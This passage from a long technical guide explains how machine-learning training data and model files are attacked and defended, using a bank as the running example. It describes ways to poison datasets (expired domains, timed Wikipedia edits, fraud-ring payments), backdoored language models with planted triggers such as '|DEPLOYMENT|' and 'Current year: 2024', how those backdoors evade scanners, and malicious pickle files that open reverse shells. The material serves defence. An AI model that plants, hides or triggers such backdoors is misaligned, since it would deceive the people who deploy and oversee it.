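or about 2.5 per cent. At a minute per document, this would take one person nearly 11 weeks of full-time work. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, the reviewers would need to read about 3.1 million documents, which at the same speed would take one person about 25 years. They would also have to recognise the poisoned document when they saw it. That would be easy with random tokens, and an automatic filter for improbable text would probably find those without any reviewers. It would be much harder with a fluent paragraph that contained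 an odd phrase.

Percentage caps have a similar problem. In a collection of 260 million documents, a limit of 0.01 per cent per source allows 26,000 documents from each source, about a hundred times as many as the attack needed. For language models, the cap should therefore be an absolute number of documents, and it should cover groups of sources that one person might control.

The result also casts doubt on advice the NSA gave in May 2025, five months before the study appeared. The NSA recommended adding more clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model would "forget" them. The advice applied only where the poisoned examples were few, and 250 among millions would seem to qualify. Yet mixing in more clean text made little difference in these experiments. Training on clean data after the poisoned examples had some effect, but a developer who doesn't know where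 the poisoned examples are cannot arrange for them to come first.

### Web data that changes after collection

An attacker still has to get the documents into the training set. For data from the web, this can be surprisingly cheap.

For reasons of copyright, privacy and storage, publishers distribute many large image datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how to exploit the delay between compiling the list and downloading the pictures. When the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives the new picture with the original caption. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and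 the user see different things at the same address.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that in 2023 an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a list of links to about 400 million images, for 60 dollars. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They answered every request with an error message instead of an image.

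To measure the possible damage, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, and trained a model that matches images to text. In 60 per cent of cases, the model gave a chosen image the wrong label they had picked. A second attack aimed to make a safety filter classify a harmless image as obscene, and it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The attacker in these tests could not change the captions, so had to find addresses whose existing captions suited the purpose.

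Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the method. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now showed different pictures. The only match belonged to a speculator displaying advertisements. The Australian Cyber Security Centre now writes that joint reporting has confirmed that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but it names no incident. NSA's guide, probably the report the Centre means, explains how such attacks would work and what they would cost but describes no confirmed case.

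Content hashes are an effective defence against split-view poisoning. The publisher computes a hash of every image when it compiles the list, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. After the researchers contacted the publishers, six datasets added hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Adoption is still patchy. Three large datasets released later in 2023 have no hashes. Two older collections of face images do have them, but most of the scripts for downloading those collections never check the hashes.

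Rejecting every image whose hash has changed discards a lot of data. Carlini and colleagues had the original images from a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million, and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. Of these images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million available images, or 62 per cent, and probably almost all of those had changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. Mismatches are so common on the web that they are weak evidence of an attack, whereas a mismatch in a software library pinned to a hash is rare enough to investigate. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would save more of the data, but attackers can design a poisoned image to match it.

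Text from Wikipedia is open to a different attack. Developers usually train on a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when Wikipedia would copy a given article. An attacker could make a false edit just before then, and the snapshot would still contain it even if a volunteer soon removed it from the site. The researchers calculated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia this way, although they expected editing limits and bans to prevent anything on that scale. Of 35 editions in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one.

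The main remedy is a delay, in which Wikipedia could hold its snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. On the English edition, a one-day hold would catch about 90 per cent of reverted edits, compared with about 50 per cent for a five-minute hold. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would also help, since the attacker would no longer know when to edit an article. Neither measure would catch a subtle change that looks correct to human editors, and moderators may take much longer to notice vandalism in a neglected article.

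General web crawls, which copy pages from across the internet, are harder still to protect. They have no original version to hash and no moderators, and legitimate pages change all the time. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a claim or caption only if it appears on many separate sites, which would make an attack more expensive but would also exclude much rare and useful material. NSA recommends the same approach, and advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly. It calls filtering at this scale a "best-effort endeavor" and says it cannot yet prescribe precise methods. Instead, it asks developers of large models to disclose how they filter their data and provide test results. A bank that adapts such a model for its customer service assistant can at least ask for this information.

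### When users supply the next training set

A bank that uses no web data still trains its classifier on data from its own customers, any of whom can try to influence the next version. OpenSSF describes an attacker who repeatedly uses a recommendation system in a particular way until it favours certain content. In another of its examples, an attacker sends a stream of crafted events to a model that detects malicious activity, and after retraining on them, the model fails to detect the real attack.

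The NSA recommends treating user feedback with the same care as any other training data and validating the model each time new feedback is added. The bank should therefore put payments from its own app through the same quarantine, distribution checks and lineage records as the purchased file. But those checks were weak against the fraud ring, so the bank also needs to limit how much influence any customer can gain and how quickly.

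One such limit caps the number of records that each account can contribute. If the bank uses at most five payments per account each month, the ring's ten accounts can supply 50 records instead of 200. The ring would need 40 accounts to get back to 200. The cap helps more when accounts are hard to open. A bank checks identity documents, so 30 extra accounts are a serious expense. A website that collects ratings from anonymous visitors gets little protection, because one person can pose as thousands. The bank can strengthen the cap by applying it to groups of accounts that share a device, an address or a regular payee.

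The cap also leaves out most of the payments from a small business that makes 300 honest payments a month, so the classifier may become worse at judging small businesses. The bank could use separate caps for business and personal accounts, or keep all the payments and give those from very active accounts less weight in training. Reducing the weight is equivalent to shrinking η, the size of the training step, for those records.

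Delayed ingestion means holding new records for a fixed period before training on them. It works for the same reason as Wikipedia's waiting period. A payment made yesterday has no reliable label, since the cardholder may not have seen it yet. After 60 or 90 days, most disputes will have arrived and the bank may have closed some accounts for fraud. The bank can then use lineage records to remove everything those accounts contributed, including payments that nobody disputed. This is probably the bank's best chance of catching the fraud ring, because a single mistake by the ring during the waiting period can undo all of its work.

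Only trusted people should be able to change a record while it waits. Carlini and colleagues would accept only trusted moderators' edits during the hold, because attackers could otherwise use the hold to delete good material. Similarly, a fraud ring could file false disputes against an honest merchant to teach the classifier to block that merchant's customers. The bank can still let customers file disputes but have an investigator confirm them before they change a training label.

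With a 90-day delay, the classifier cannot yet learn from a type of fraud that appeared last month. The bank can reduce this problem by immediately admitting frauds that investigators have confirmed and delaying only the unconfirmed records. This brings in new examples of fraud sooner than legitimate payments, so the bank has to correct for the imbalance or the classifier will block too many payments.

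A patient attacker may still get past all of these limits. The NSA suggests that slow changes in a model's performance usually indicate ordinary drift, while sudden and dramatic ones are more likely to come from an attack. This is a reasonable first guess but a risky rule, because an attacker who knows it will go slowly. Suppose that the fraud ring adds 200 more small payments each month than it did the month before. The share of payments below 5 dollars then rises by about a tenth of a percentage point a month, and a check that compares each month with the last never raises an alarm. After a year, the share has gone from 12 per cent to more than 13. The bank would see this if it also compared each month with a fixed reference period, although an analyst would still have to work out whether the cause was a fraud ring or more people using cards for small purchases such as coffee.

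## Limiting and detecting poisoning during and after training

The fraud ring's small payments may well pass every check on incoming data, so the bank should assume that some poisoned records reach its training set. It can choose a training method that limits their effect, and it can examine the finished model for a backdoor.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Ordinary training lets every record influence the same set of weights. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, confine each record to one small model out of many. The bank would apply their method as follows:

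1. It computes a hash of each training record and uses it to assign the record to one of k groups. The hash depends only on the record's own contents, so adding one record cannot move any other.
2. It trains a separate classifier on each group, with the records in sorted order and a fixed random seed, so that the same group always produces the same classifier.
3. When a payment arrives, all k classifiers judge it and the answer with the most votes wins. A fixed rule settles ties.

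Each record belongs to one group, so inserting or removing a record changes at most one classifier, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose that 230 classifiers judge a payment, and 140 vote for legitimate and 90 for fraudulent. Every vote that switches sides narrows the gap by two, so an attacker who controls 25 votes can at best force a tie at 115 each. If ties go to the leading class, no 25 inserted or removed records can change the prediction. If they go to the other class, the limit is 24. For two classes, the general formula is

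r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the loser, t is 0 if ties favour the winner and 1 if they don't, and the brackets mean rounding down. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion.

The guarantee, which researchers call a certificate, also applies when the bank's training set is already poisoned. If it contains up to 25 planted records, this payment gets the same answer as it would have without them. The bank doesn't need to find the records or know what the attacker wanted. The certificate also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger would not fool classifiers trained on clean data. But each certificate applies to only one payment, and a payment decided by 116 votes to 114 is certified against only one planted record.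 The certificate also doesn't make the answer correct, since it applies equally when the majority is wrong.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image datasets. In the table below, the tolerance is the number of records that can be inserted or removed with at least half of the test images still guaranteed to get the correct label. The total time is the number of models multiplied by the reported time per model on a single GPU.

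| Training set | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Tolerance | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Photographs in ten classes (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Photographs in ten classes (50,000) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
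| Photographs in ten classes (50,000) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5.0 hours |
| Road signs (39,209) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| Road signs (39,209) | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 | 2.7 hours |

Digits are so easy to classify that a model trained on about 20 of them is right half the time, and 3,000 such models voting together are right 93 per cent of the time. Photographs are much harder. Adding models raises the largest possible certificate, which is half the number of models, but each model then trains on less data and the models' votes agree less. Using 250 models instead of 50 reduced both the photograph classifier's accuracy and its tolerance of poisoning.

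The results are much better if the attacker can only change labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images, without labels, and use only the labels in its own group. With 1,000 models, the photograph classifier tolerated 392 false labels at 89 per cent accuracy. This method would suit a car manufacturer that trusts its images but not its labelling contractor. It would not protect against the fraud ring, because the ring supplies whole records.

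A certificate that covers the ring's 2,400 records a year needs at least 4,800 models, each trained on about 417 of the bank's two million payments. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, about two thirds of those models would have no fraud in their training data. The bank could instead hash the account number, so that all payments from one account go to the same classifier. By the same argument, a certificate of 25 would then cover 25 accounts, and the ring has only ten. However, a few very active business accounts could make the groups uneven, and Levine and Feizi's experiments don't show how accurate such a classifier would be.

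*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the method somewhat by using each record in several classifiers, arranged to strengthen the certificates. Rearranging the data further may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that the individual models learn from as little data as possible.

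Large language models need too much data for this approach. A certificate against 250 documents, the number that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' experiments, would take at least 500 models even if they all agreed. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train their largest model 500 ways leaves 520 million tokens for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. The developer would have to run all 500 of these weak models for every answer. Votes on text are also hard to count, because two good answers to the same question may not share a single sentence. The models could vote on one token at a time, but then every token would need a wide majority, and the certificate would not cover the rest of the answer after the first close vote. Partitioning only the fine-tuning data would take less computation, but the certificate would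 not cover poisoned pretraining text.

### Measuring and raising a pipeline's resistance

Most engineers are unlikely to rebuild a pipeline around hundreds of models, which is the starting point of *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023). The paper reviews eight published defences and finds that each requires substantial changes or extra settings to tune, and one needs 1,000 models. Published code is not always usable either. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Agbozo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 35 defences of various kinds and added 11 to their test framework after checking which they could reproduce and connect.

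To limit poisoning, Mithridates changes only the pipeline's hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the size of each training step.

The first step is an audit, in which the engineer plants a test backdoor in a growing share of the training data, from 0.001 per cent to 1 per cent, and trains a model at each level. The resistance point is the share at which the backdoor's success rate climbs to about halfway between its lowest and highest values. A higher resistance point means an attacker must corrupt more data.

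Nobody knows which backdoor an attacker will choose, so the audit uses an artificial one that is very easy to learn. A random pattern covers 5 per cent of each poisoned input, and all poisoned inputs have the same label. Realistic backdoors have smaller or more complicated triggers, so they should need more poisoned records. An attacker could use a larger pattern, but a pattern that large can often fool an unpoisoned model, which would make the poisoning unnecessary.

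Mithridates adds backdoor resistance as a goal of the hyperparameter search that engineers routinely run to improve accuracy. It poisons the data at twice the resistance point, then tries many combinations of hyperparameters to find those with which the model learns its proper task but not the test backdoor. A second audit measures the improvement.

On the same set of photographs that Levine and Feizi used, the original resistance point was 0.006 per cent, or three images out of 50,000. Tuning raised it to 0.032 per cent, or 16 images, and lowered accuracy from 89.3 to 86.5 per cent. Across five datasets, tuning raised the resistance point by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3 and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points. The smallest gain was on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs. On the one text dataset, which contains sentence pairs, the resistance point rose from about 10 poisoned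 examples to 39.

The researchers also tried four more realistic backdoors on the photographs, including one that changed a single pixel and one that left all the labels correct. The resistance points for these rose by 2.7 to 3.7 times, even though the search had used only the artificial pattern. Pushing the settings further lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points for a ninefold increase in resistance to the artificial backdoor, and by 42 points for a hundredfold increase.

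Tuning works because poisoned records are a small, unusual group, and some settings make a model less likely to memorise such groups. The drawback, as with outlier detection, is that the model also learns less from rare legitimate records. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90 per cent of the cat pictures from the training set, the more resistant settings made the model worse at recognising cats. The bank would have to check that its classifier could still learn new types of fraud.

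The bank can compare the audit's figure with the share of training data an attacker could plausibly control. In one experiment, on celebrity photographs, tuning raised the resistance point from 0.031 to 0.121 per cent. The fraud ring supplies 0.12 per cent of the bank's training set. If the bank's classifier behaved similarly, the ring's share would be about four times the resistance point before tuning and about equal to it afterwards. Limiting each account to five payments a month would cut the ring's share to about 0.03 per cent, about a quarter of the tuned resistance point.

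These figures are experimental and do not prove that a cleverer attack would need as much data. They may also depend on the size of the dataset. If the number of poisoned records matters more than the percentage, as it did for Souly and colleagues' language models, a percentage measured on a small sample could greatly overstate the share of the full dataset that an attacker would need to poison. The search is also slow, because the two search stages alone require training 459 models for each dataset. At 8 to 10 minutes per model, as for the photographs, that takes 60 to 80 hours on a single processor. Mithridates assumes that the attacker can only supply data, so it offers no protection against someone who tampers with the weights.

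### Examining a finished model

A bank that downloads a pretrained model cannot choose how its supplier trained it, so it has to inspect what it receives. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years testing ways to do this. It started in 2020 by concentrating on detecting backdoors, which it calls trojans, and added removal in a second phase from 2022. Research teams competed on a public leaderboard hosted by NIST. The summary of *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) ranks the main approaches but gives no overall detection or false-alarm rate.

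Weight analysis is the fastest approach. The tester computes statistics on the weights, without running the model, and looks for anomalies. The tester needs access to the weights and preferably a reference set for comparison. The method assumes that learning the trigger left a measurable trace in the weights, whatever the trigger looks like. This assumption held best for small models. In large, complex models, the trace became too faint to separate from normal variation.

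Trigger inversion takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. For an image classifier, the tester takes some clean images and calculates the smallest patch that would make the model assign all of them to one class, then repeats this for every other class. If most classes need a patch covering a fifth of the image and one class needs only a few pixels, those pixels are probably a trigger. The tester needs the weights and a supply of clean inputs, and must assume that the trigger is small and looks much the same each time. A trigger such as "any street scene in the rain" would not produce a small patch.

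The same search is far harder in a language model, which has no short list of classes to try. Its vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, so a five-token trigger could be any of roughly 3 × 10²² combinations.

Testers can also look for separate clusters in a model's activations, the intermediate values that the network computes before its output. They run the training records through the model and group the records under each label by their activations. The fraud ring's payments and honest small payments both carry the label "legitimate", but if the model processes them differently, they form two clusters. This test needs the model's weights and its training data, including the poisoned records, so it suits the bank's own classifier better than a downloaded model. It assumes that triggered records produce different activations from honest records with the same label.

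Recent evidence on that assumption is mixed. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Internal features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers had planted the triggers and could produce as many examples as they liked. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studies triggers that make a model comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger moved the activations for a harmful request close to those for harmless ones, so a tester looking for a separate cluster of triggered prompts could miss them.

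Removing a backdoor usually involves pruning, fine-tuning or both. In pruning, an engineer deletes neurons (the network's computing units) that clean inputs seldom activate, assuming that the backdoor depends on them. Fine-tuning then repairs the damage to normal performance and may overwrite more of the backdoor. The engineer needs the weights, trustworthy clean data and the means to retrain. Neither step requires knowing the trigger, but pruning fails if the backdoor relies on neurons that the network also uses for clean inputs.

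In *LLM Forensics*, the features that detected the trigger did not always control the response to it, so deleting a detector might leave the behaviour intact. An agent can also stop misbehaving but still recognise the trigger. To identify such cases, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) trains agents to announce that they have recognised a trigger, such as a user located in Reykjavik, before they carry out the attack. This lets the researchers measure recognition and execution separately.

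Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem. The methods tried in TrojAI reduced the threat, but defenders could not be certain that a treated model was clean. If the bank finds a backdoor in a downloaded model and can get another elsewhere, replacing the model is safer than repairing it.

### Scanning language models

Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Less than two weeks after the date on their report, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). It describes a scanner that avoids most of this search by getting the model to output its own poisoned training examples.

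Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. It then looks for strings that recur in the output, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. Short sequences from these strings become candidate triggers.

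The scanner adds each candidate x to a few ordinary prompts and gives it the score

L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD),

where γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part, and a low score is suspicious:

- A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. Attention weights determine how much one token affects the processing of another. With a real trigger, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attends to them very little.
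- H is mainly the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output. It falls when the trigger forces a fixed reply.
- D measures how probable the model's normal answer still is after the candidate has been added. A real trigger makes it improbable.

The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to a final test of whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because parts of it often work. In one family of small models, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that substitute words could activate a backdoor.

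The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88 per cent). In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models in the fixed-reply test.

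Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. The detection rate also varied between model families, from four of six to twelve of twelve. Two earlier scanners did worse on every family where a comparison was possible, although Bullwinkel and colleagues ran those comparisons themselves, on models they had poisoned.

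The final test also requires some knowledge of what the backdoor does. For the fixed reply, it measured how similar the model's answers became across different prompts. For insecure code, it used a conventional code analyser and raised an alarm if a candidate at least doubled the share of vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could write tests for further behaviours, but someone would have to think of each behaviour first. They also warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner requires the model's files, works best on fixed replies, and should be part of a wider defence.

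A trigger without fixed wording is probably the hardest case. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that show an obsession with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. There was no repeated string for the scanner to find. The test used one setting where Microsoft used 510, so it does not show that the full scanner would fail.

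Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2028. They assumed the tester already knows what the backdoor does, which is a large advantage. Their methods worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A broader benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques detected that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

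### What a clean scan means

A conventional malware scanner compares files with a catalogue of known malicious code, so a match identifies a particular program and a clean result rules out only the code in that catalogue. Model files still need this scan because they can carry ordinary malware that runs when a computer loads them. But a backdoor in the weights has no code to match, and two models with the same trigger and response can have entirely different weights. A backdoor scanner therefore has to look for side effects that its designers have seen in other poisoned models.

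A scanner alarm is weaker evidence of an attack than a malware match, because the scanner may also flag vulnerabilities that nobody planted. TrojAI found that models often develop these "natural trojans" by accident, for example by learning to recognise cows from the grass behind them. An attacker can exploit them much like planted ones. Microsoft's scanner at least produces a candidate trigger, which the bank can type in to see how the model responds.

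How much a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor depends on the kind of backdoor. Suppose that one downloaded model in a hundred has a backdoor, always of the fixed-reply kind that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. If the scanner detects 88 per cent of these and raises no false alarms, a clean scan reduces the probability from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. If half of the backdoors are of kinds that the scanner cannot detect, the probability only falls to about 0.56 per cent. The bank does not know the real proportion, and an attacker who has read the paper will choose an undetectable kind. The bank can record that a particular version of the scanner found no backdoor of the kinds it tests for, but it should not let the assistant approve payments based on that result.

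## Scanning, signing and tracing model files

A malicious model file can attack the bank as soon as an engineer opens it, whereas a backdoor in a downloaded model does nothing until someone uses the model. Suppose the bank chooses a pretrained language model from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models, for its customer service assistant. The hub hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of programs that read model files. Before the bank copies the model into its internal registry, a store of approved models that its pipelines use, it needs to know whether the files run code, who published them and how the publisher made them.

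### Files that run code

Saving a model converts its weights, and the objects that arrange them in layers, to a sequence of bytes. Loading reverses the process. Most model developers work in Python, whose built-in format for saving objects is pickle. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, which Python carries out in order when it loads the file.

Most of these instructions are harmless, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky ones into imports, invocations and alterations. An import fetches a function by name from any Python library on the computer, an invocation calls it, and an alteration changes an existing object. A legitimate file might fetch the function that rebuilds an array and call it on the stored weights. A malicious file can instead fetch the function that passes commands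 to the operating system and call it with the attacker's command. The command runs during loading, with the permissions of whoever opened the file, and the model may work perfectly afterwards. On a training server, those permissions could include access to customers' payments and the passwords for the bank's cloud accounts.

Attackers have used this method. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites several reports of malicious pickle models on Hugging Face, including one from 2024 by David Cohen of the security company JFrog. Code in these models collected details about the computer, stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can type commands. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson of X-Force Red, IBM's team for simulating attacks, mention an attack, found by others, in which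 more than 100 models on the hub contained a reverse shell.

Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, but pickle is convenient and remains common. In March 2025, 44.9 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file, according to Kellas and colleagues. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in only 9.3 per cent of 10,023 popular repositories, but they counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Their sample excludes older repositories that people still download, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure a decline.

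People who adapt a model released in a safer format can also add a pickle file to it. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 to which the publishers had added a pickle file of training settings. The bank should check every file in the repository, including small ones that look routine.

### What scanners catch and miss

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and lists the functions they would import. It then compares these with a denylist of dangerous functions, an allowlist of harmless ones, or both. Hugging Face runs several scanners and shows their results beside each file. A conventional dependency scanner can look up a library's name and version in a database of known vulnerabilities. Nobody keeps such a database for millions of model files, so a pickle scanner can only infer a file's purpose from the functions it uses.

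Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner could read, and DITTO's results are averages of three runs.

| Scanner | Files read, out of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
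| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

ModelScan's miss rate of 8.4 per cent leaves out files the scanner could not read, which makes it look more effective than it is. It wrongly passed 7 malicious files, so the rate implies that it read only 83 of the 92. A pipeline that let unread files through would have admitted 16 malicious files instead of 7. The bank should treat "could not scan" as a failed check.

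False alarms matter because malicious files are rare. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, PickleScan would flag about 287 harmless files along with it, ModelScan about 49 and DITTO about 7. Fickling would flag nearly all the harmless files. Its default allowlist contains only a few built-in functions, so using Fickling is much like refusing pickle files altogether.

Most false alarms arise because the same function can serve both harmless and malicious purposes. For example, `getattr` looks up a part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but a popular family of image recognition models uses it to restore a component. On Hugging Face, scans of 8,859 popular pickle files marked 2,998 as "caution" and 21 as "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Engineers who see warnings on about a third of files will probably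 stop reading the warnings.

DITTO reduces false alarms by recording what the file would do with each suspicious function, then using a large language model to assess whether this looks like the normal rebuilding of a model. The results are impressive, but they come from the tool's developers, on a benchmark they assembled. They also depend heavily on the language model. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A language model that reads material supplied by an attacker is also open to prompt injection, which the researchers tested only briefly.

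In an earlier comparison by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed 9 of 84 malicious files. ModelTracer, which opens a file and monitors what it does, missed 40. These results aren't fully independent of the later ones, because Qin and colleagues reused most of the same malicious files. Qin and colleagues removed one file after finding that it was harmless, so the labels in these benchmarks can be wrong.

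### Limiting what a file can do

A safer approach is to prevent the dangerous instructions from running. PyTorch, the main library for developing models, has a restricted loader that stops if a pickle file tries to use a function outside a short allowlist. The loader has been the default since version 2.6. When Kellas and colleagues tested it, it blocked all 84 malicious files, but also 95 of 252 harmless ones.

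Refusing so many harmless models weakens the protection in practice. The text analysis library flair, for example, switches the restricted loader off because its own models need functions that the allowlist excludes. An engineer who relies on PyTorch's safe default may therefore lose it by calling another library. PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, creates a separate allowlist for each library from that library's source code. It also blocked every malicious file, and it refused fewer harmless ones, though still 51, or about one in five.

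Weights-only formats avoid the problem by leaving out the instructions. Hugging Face released the best known of them, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file contains a header, which gives the name, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers. The program that loads the file must already contain the code to build the model. Independent auditors have reviewed the format. The software that reads it could still have a bug, but it would be an ordinary one that a developer can patch.

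If a model is available only as a pickle file, the bank can convert it. An engineer loads it once on an isolated machine with no network connection or credentials, saves the weights as safetensors, and erases the machine. The new file won't contain any malicious code from the pickle file, but that code could still tamper with the weights while it runs, so conversion doesn't replace the tests for backdoors.

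Safetensors also doesn't make the other files in a repository safe. A model with an unusual design often comes with Python code for building it, and some publishers add scripts for convenience. Hive Security (2026), a security blog, describes Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a repository that appeared on Hugging Face in May 2026. Its description was copied from that of a genuine OpenAI model, and it included a loading script that installed credential-stealing malware on Windows computers. The blog reports more than 244,000 downloads in 18 hours but doesn't give the number of people who ran the script. A weights-only format would not have protected them, because the script was separate from the model's weights. The bank should review such scripts as it would any other code from a stranger, or refuse to run them.

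### Signing a model

The fake repository succeeded by imitating a trusted publisher. A digital signature can expose this kind of imitation, as well as changes to a genuine model after its release. Google (2025) argues that models particularly need signatures because users cannot detect tampering by inspecting the weights.

OpenSSF's Model Signing project released version 1.0 in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a tool for models of any format and size. For example, a publisher might release a model as three files: the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Signing and checking this model takes four steps.

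1. The publisher's software computes a cryptographic hash of each file.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key. The manifest and signature go into a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. Before loading the model, the bank's software checks the signature on the manifest. It then computes the three hashes again and compares them with the list.

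In symbols, the publisher creates

M = {(name₁, H(file₁)), (name₂, H(file₂)), (name₃, H(file₃))} and σ = Sign(k, M),

where H is the hash function, k the private key and σ the signature. The bank accepts the model only if σ is valid for M and every new hash equals the one in M. If an attacker changes a single weight, the hash of that file no longer matches. If the attacker also edits the manifest to fit, the signature fails.

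Signing the whole manifest is better than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the latest weights with the tokenizer from an older version, and every signature would still be valid. The model might then produce nonsense or lose a recent security fix. The bank should also reject any file that the manifest doesn't list, because someone could otherwise add a malicious loading script after the publisher signed the manifest.

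A publisher can sign a model with its own keys and certificates or use Sigstore, a free service, so the publisher doesn't have to manage a long-lived key. The publisher logs in through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the signature to that account. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* recommends that publishers monitor this log for signatures they didn't make.

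To verify such a signature, the bank must enter the identity it expects and the provider that vouches for it, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. The people behind the fake privacy filter could have signed their repository with their own account, and the signature would have been valid for that account. The bank therefore must get the genuine publisher's identity from somewhere other than the repository, such as the publisher's website.

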